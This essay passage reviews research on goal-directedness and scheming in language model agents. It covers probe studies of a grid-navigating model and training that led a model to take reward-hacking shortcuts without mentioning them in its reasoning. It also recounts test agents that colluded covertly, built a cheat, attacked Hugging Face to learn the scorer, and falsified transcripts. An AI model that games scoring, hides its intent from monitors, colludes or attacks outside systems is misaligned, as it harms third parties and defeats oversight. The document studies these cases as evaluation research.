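A model can also use all its skill and still fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes inside GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model. The model received a full square grid as text and had to cross it to a goal, one step at a time. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes with a single route. Arghal and colleagues made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

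The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the mazes. An agent with a goal and limited ability would show this pattern, but so would an agent following a collection of rules of thumb.

In their next, more informative test, Arghal and colleagues reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes do not make a grid harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. A habit such as the CoinRun agent's running to the right would have produced a difference.

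They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

We should compare the second figure, 75%, with a baseline of roughly 50%, because about half of all possible moves on an open floor bring an agent closer to any given square. The agent also made few mistakes here, since 97.2% of its moves were optimal.

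In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, which suggests a preference if it would otherwise have used the two routes equally often. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the distraction, but with about 100 runs of each kind, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

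They suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the prompt's instruction. This is a conjecture, though it fits what Brown and Young found in their maze agents. Whether or not it is correct, the description "it wants to reach the goal square" predicts most of what the agent does, and adding "and it is somewhat drawn to keys" predicts a little more.

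### Maps and plans inside the model

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, like those Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban, to decode the model's internal activity from just before and just after it wrote its reasoning. One task was to identify what was on each square: the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A linear probe was only 39.1% accurate on 11-by-11 grids, but a small neural network was 75.7% accurate.

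The resulting maps were blurry. The probe nearly always marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but it also marked neighbouring squares and often missed walls. Its top prediction for each position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

The probes' accuracy on the map fell from about 75% to 60% after the model wrote out its reasoning. A second type of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. The best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the reasoning and 66.5% using activity from after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Activity from before the reasoning was better for predicting all of the first five moves, with 7.3% correct compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid and a longer plan towards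 the next step.

However, random guessing is a weak baseline for a sequence of moves. Paths across a grid often continue in a straight line, so a probe that had learned only this pattern would also beat random guessing.

When an agent makes a wrong move, we can check whether the move would have been right on the map decoded from its activity, which we couldn't do from behaviour alone. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from a mistaken map of the grid rather than a weak commitment to the goal.

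I think the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The rate was highest, at 88.4%, in grids with few walls, where several moves are often equally good and a wrong move can easily suit a slightly different map. In the mazes it was 37.4%. The real grid also accounted for the agent's moves better than the decoded map did (about 87% compared with 82.5%).

The decoded maps did better than the real grid once Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions, up to ten, for the agent and the goal. They take this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty. But if a move counts as right whenever it suits any of the candidate positions, each extra candidate makes success easier, just as extra targets on the wall make it easier for Dembski's archer to hit one.

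### From decoding to cause

As in Sokoban, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Here the whole grid was in the prompt, so the information had to be present in some form, and a powerful enough probe could compute a map from it that the model never uses. To guard against this, Arghal and colleagues tried plan probes of different sizes. The largest did no better overall than the medium one, which would be surprising if the probes were solving the mazes themselves.

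To test whether the model uses the information, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was on a different square. Replacing the activity in one layer, at the places where their probes had worked, did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the action.

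Replacing the activations at every layer over the text of the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so the resulting change in its moves doesn't show that the map found by the probe guides the agent. Arghal and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and leave the question of cause open. In Sokoban, by contrast, rewriting the decoded plan usually changed the next move to match.

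### Lessons from a chimpanzee

The claim that models scheme is more ambitious than any claim in the grid-world study. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach human language to apes. They find that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and had no strong theory of what they were testing. They see the same risks in research on scheming.

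The best-known case from that period is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who learned to make many signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of Nim's conversations and found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. A list of Nim's most impressive sentences would not have shown this. Similarly, a model that appears to plot may be following a cue in its prompt, and a published transcript is often one that someone picked out of many.

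The remedy is to state in advance what a scheming model would do that an ordinary one wouldn't, and to run the same test without the suspected cue. The grid-world study applies this approach on a small scale by comparing grids with and without the key. Mario Giulianelli, who led the study, is also one of Summerfield's co-authors.

Ambiguous wording makes the problem worse. "The model tried to avoid being shut down" may mean only that the model took actions that would have kept it running, or it may mean that the model foresaw the shutdown and chose those actions to prevent it. The first meaning can apply to a model that would have taken the same actions if no shutdown had been planned.

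Researchers on the other side can answer that a mistake has different consequences in the two cases. If people were wrong about Nim, the harm was to a scientific theory. A model that disables its monitoring does the same damage whether or not "scheming" is the right word.

Waiting for clearer behaviour may not reveal whether a model has a long-term goal. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, doubted in The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that current models are covertly working towards a lasting goal. He thinks they mostly seek reward or the approval of whatever grades them, but he warned that a model with a real long-term goal could behave identically to one that is only gaming a test.

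This is a good argument for taking precautions before the question is settled, but it doesn't make the evidence for scheming any stronger.

Some of these researchers have accepted part of the criticism. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, notes that qualitative arguments dominate the debate about why some traits spread during training. It proposes a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common, which would let people test those arguments.

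### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

A language model often writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it acts. This text can contain direct statements of motive, such as a plan to fool a test, which can help researchers choose between hypotheses that explain the model's behaviour equally well. The value of these statements as evidence depends on how developers treated the chain of thought during training.

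Google tested this by accident when a penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that exploit the way a task is scored, also applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

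During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. But it was a single small run, and Google did not use it for any released model.

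Suppose that a model never mentions a shortcut in its reasoning unless it takes one. The reasoning behind an honest solution then never mentions a shortcut. When the solution was a shortcut, the probability that the reasoning did not mention it was 11.2% at the start of training and 36.4% at the end. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut therefore became weaker evidence of honesty, with its likelihood ratio falling from about 9 to less than 3. If one solution in ten is a shortcut, the probability that a solution is a shortcut when its reasoning mentions none rose from 1.2% to 3.9%.

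A model that writes that it is about to cheat is still far more likely to be cheating than one that doesn't, because the penalty gave it no reason to confess falsely. This kind of training mostly makes the absence of a confession weaker evidence that the model isn't cheating.

Anthropic has also accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that people may see a model misbehave and wrongly conclude that the misbehaviour was unintentional because the model's reasoning shows no sign of intent. Models may also differ in how well they can control what they write. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any model available in October 2026, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for this ability did not yet exist.

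### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside investigators, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, study the agents' reasoning. The investigators published their conclusions in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

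In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, which served as proof of success. Some of the tasks were impossible by accident. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages, and many of them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

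METR considered whether the agents carried out the attack to steal the answers or to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Either motive would lead an agent to look for information about the test, so the attack alone doesn't distinguish between them.

The agents may have attacked to steal answers or to learn how the scorer worked, and what they already had and believed helps to tell these motives apart. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they had a universal cheat within four hours, days before the attack, so they had little need to steal answers they could already produce. However, they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. An agent in that position would want to know exactly what the scorer checked. The messages and reasoning that METR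 read contained many attempts to find out, and the attack grew out of these attempts. METR concluded that understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents feared, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had. An observer who knew how the scorer worked and saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain why they went to so much trouble. As with Bellot and colleagues' medical AI, the observer would also have needed to know what the agents believed, and here the observer could learn this from their written reasoning.

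The agents' records also seem fairly trustworthy on this point. The agents thought the scorer would read them, so they had a reason to appear innocent, but many discussed cheating anyway.

Other motives are harder to determine. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task in order to learn something useful to the rest. This suggests concern for the group, although some of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so may have had little to lose. Among 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Those nine may have been doing what another agent asked rather than pursuing a goal of their own. The records may not show whether an agent wanted to pass, wanted every agent to pass or only wanted to finish its current work.

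*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one agent that refused to take part and called another agent's actions malicious. So the situation did not force every agent to join in, although one refusal is little evidence of how many others would have refused.

METR acknowledged the limits of its evidence. Its three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts, far more than they could read in the time they had, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI supplied the data, which was missing a small part of the communication of the agents under study. Those agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale in the cases it found.

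None of this seems likely to reverse the conclusion about the scorer, which rests on a pattern across many agents' messages and on the order of events. A direct test would rerun the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the environment, after truthfully telling half of the agents that the scorer checks only the answer. If METR is right about the motive, those agents should submit the answers they have worked out and stop investigating the scorer, while the others continue.
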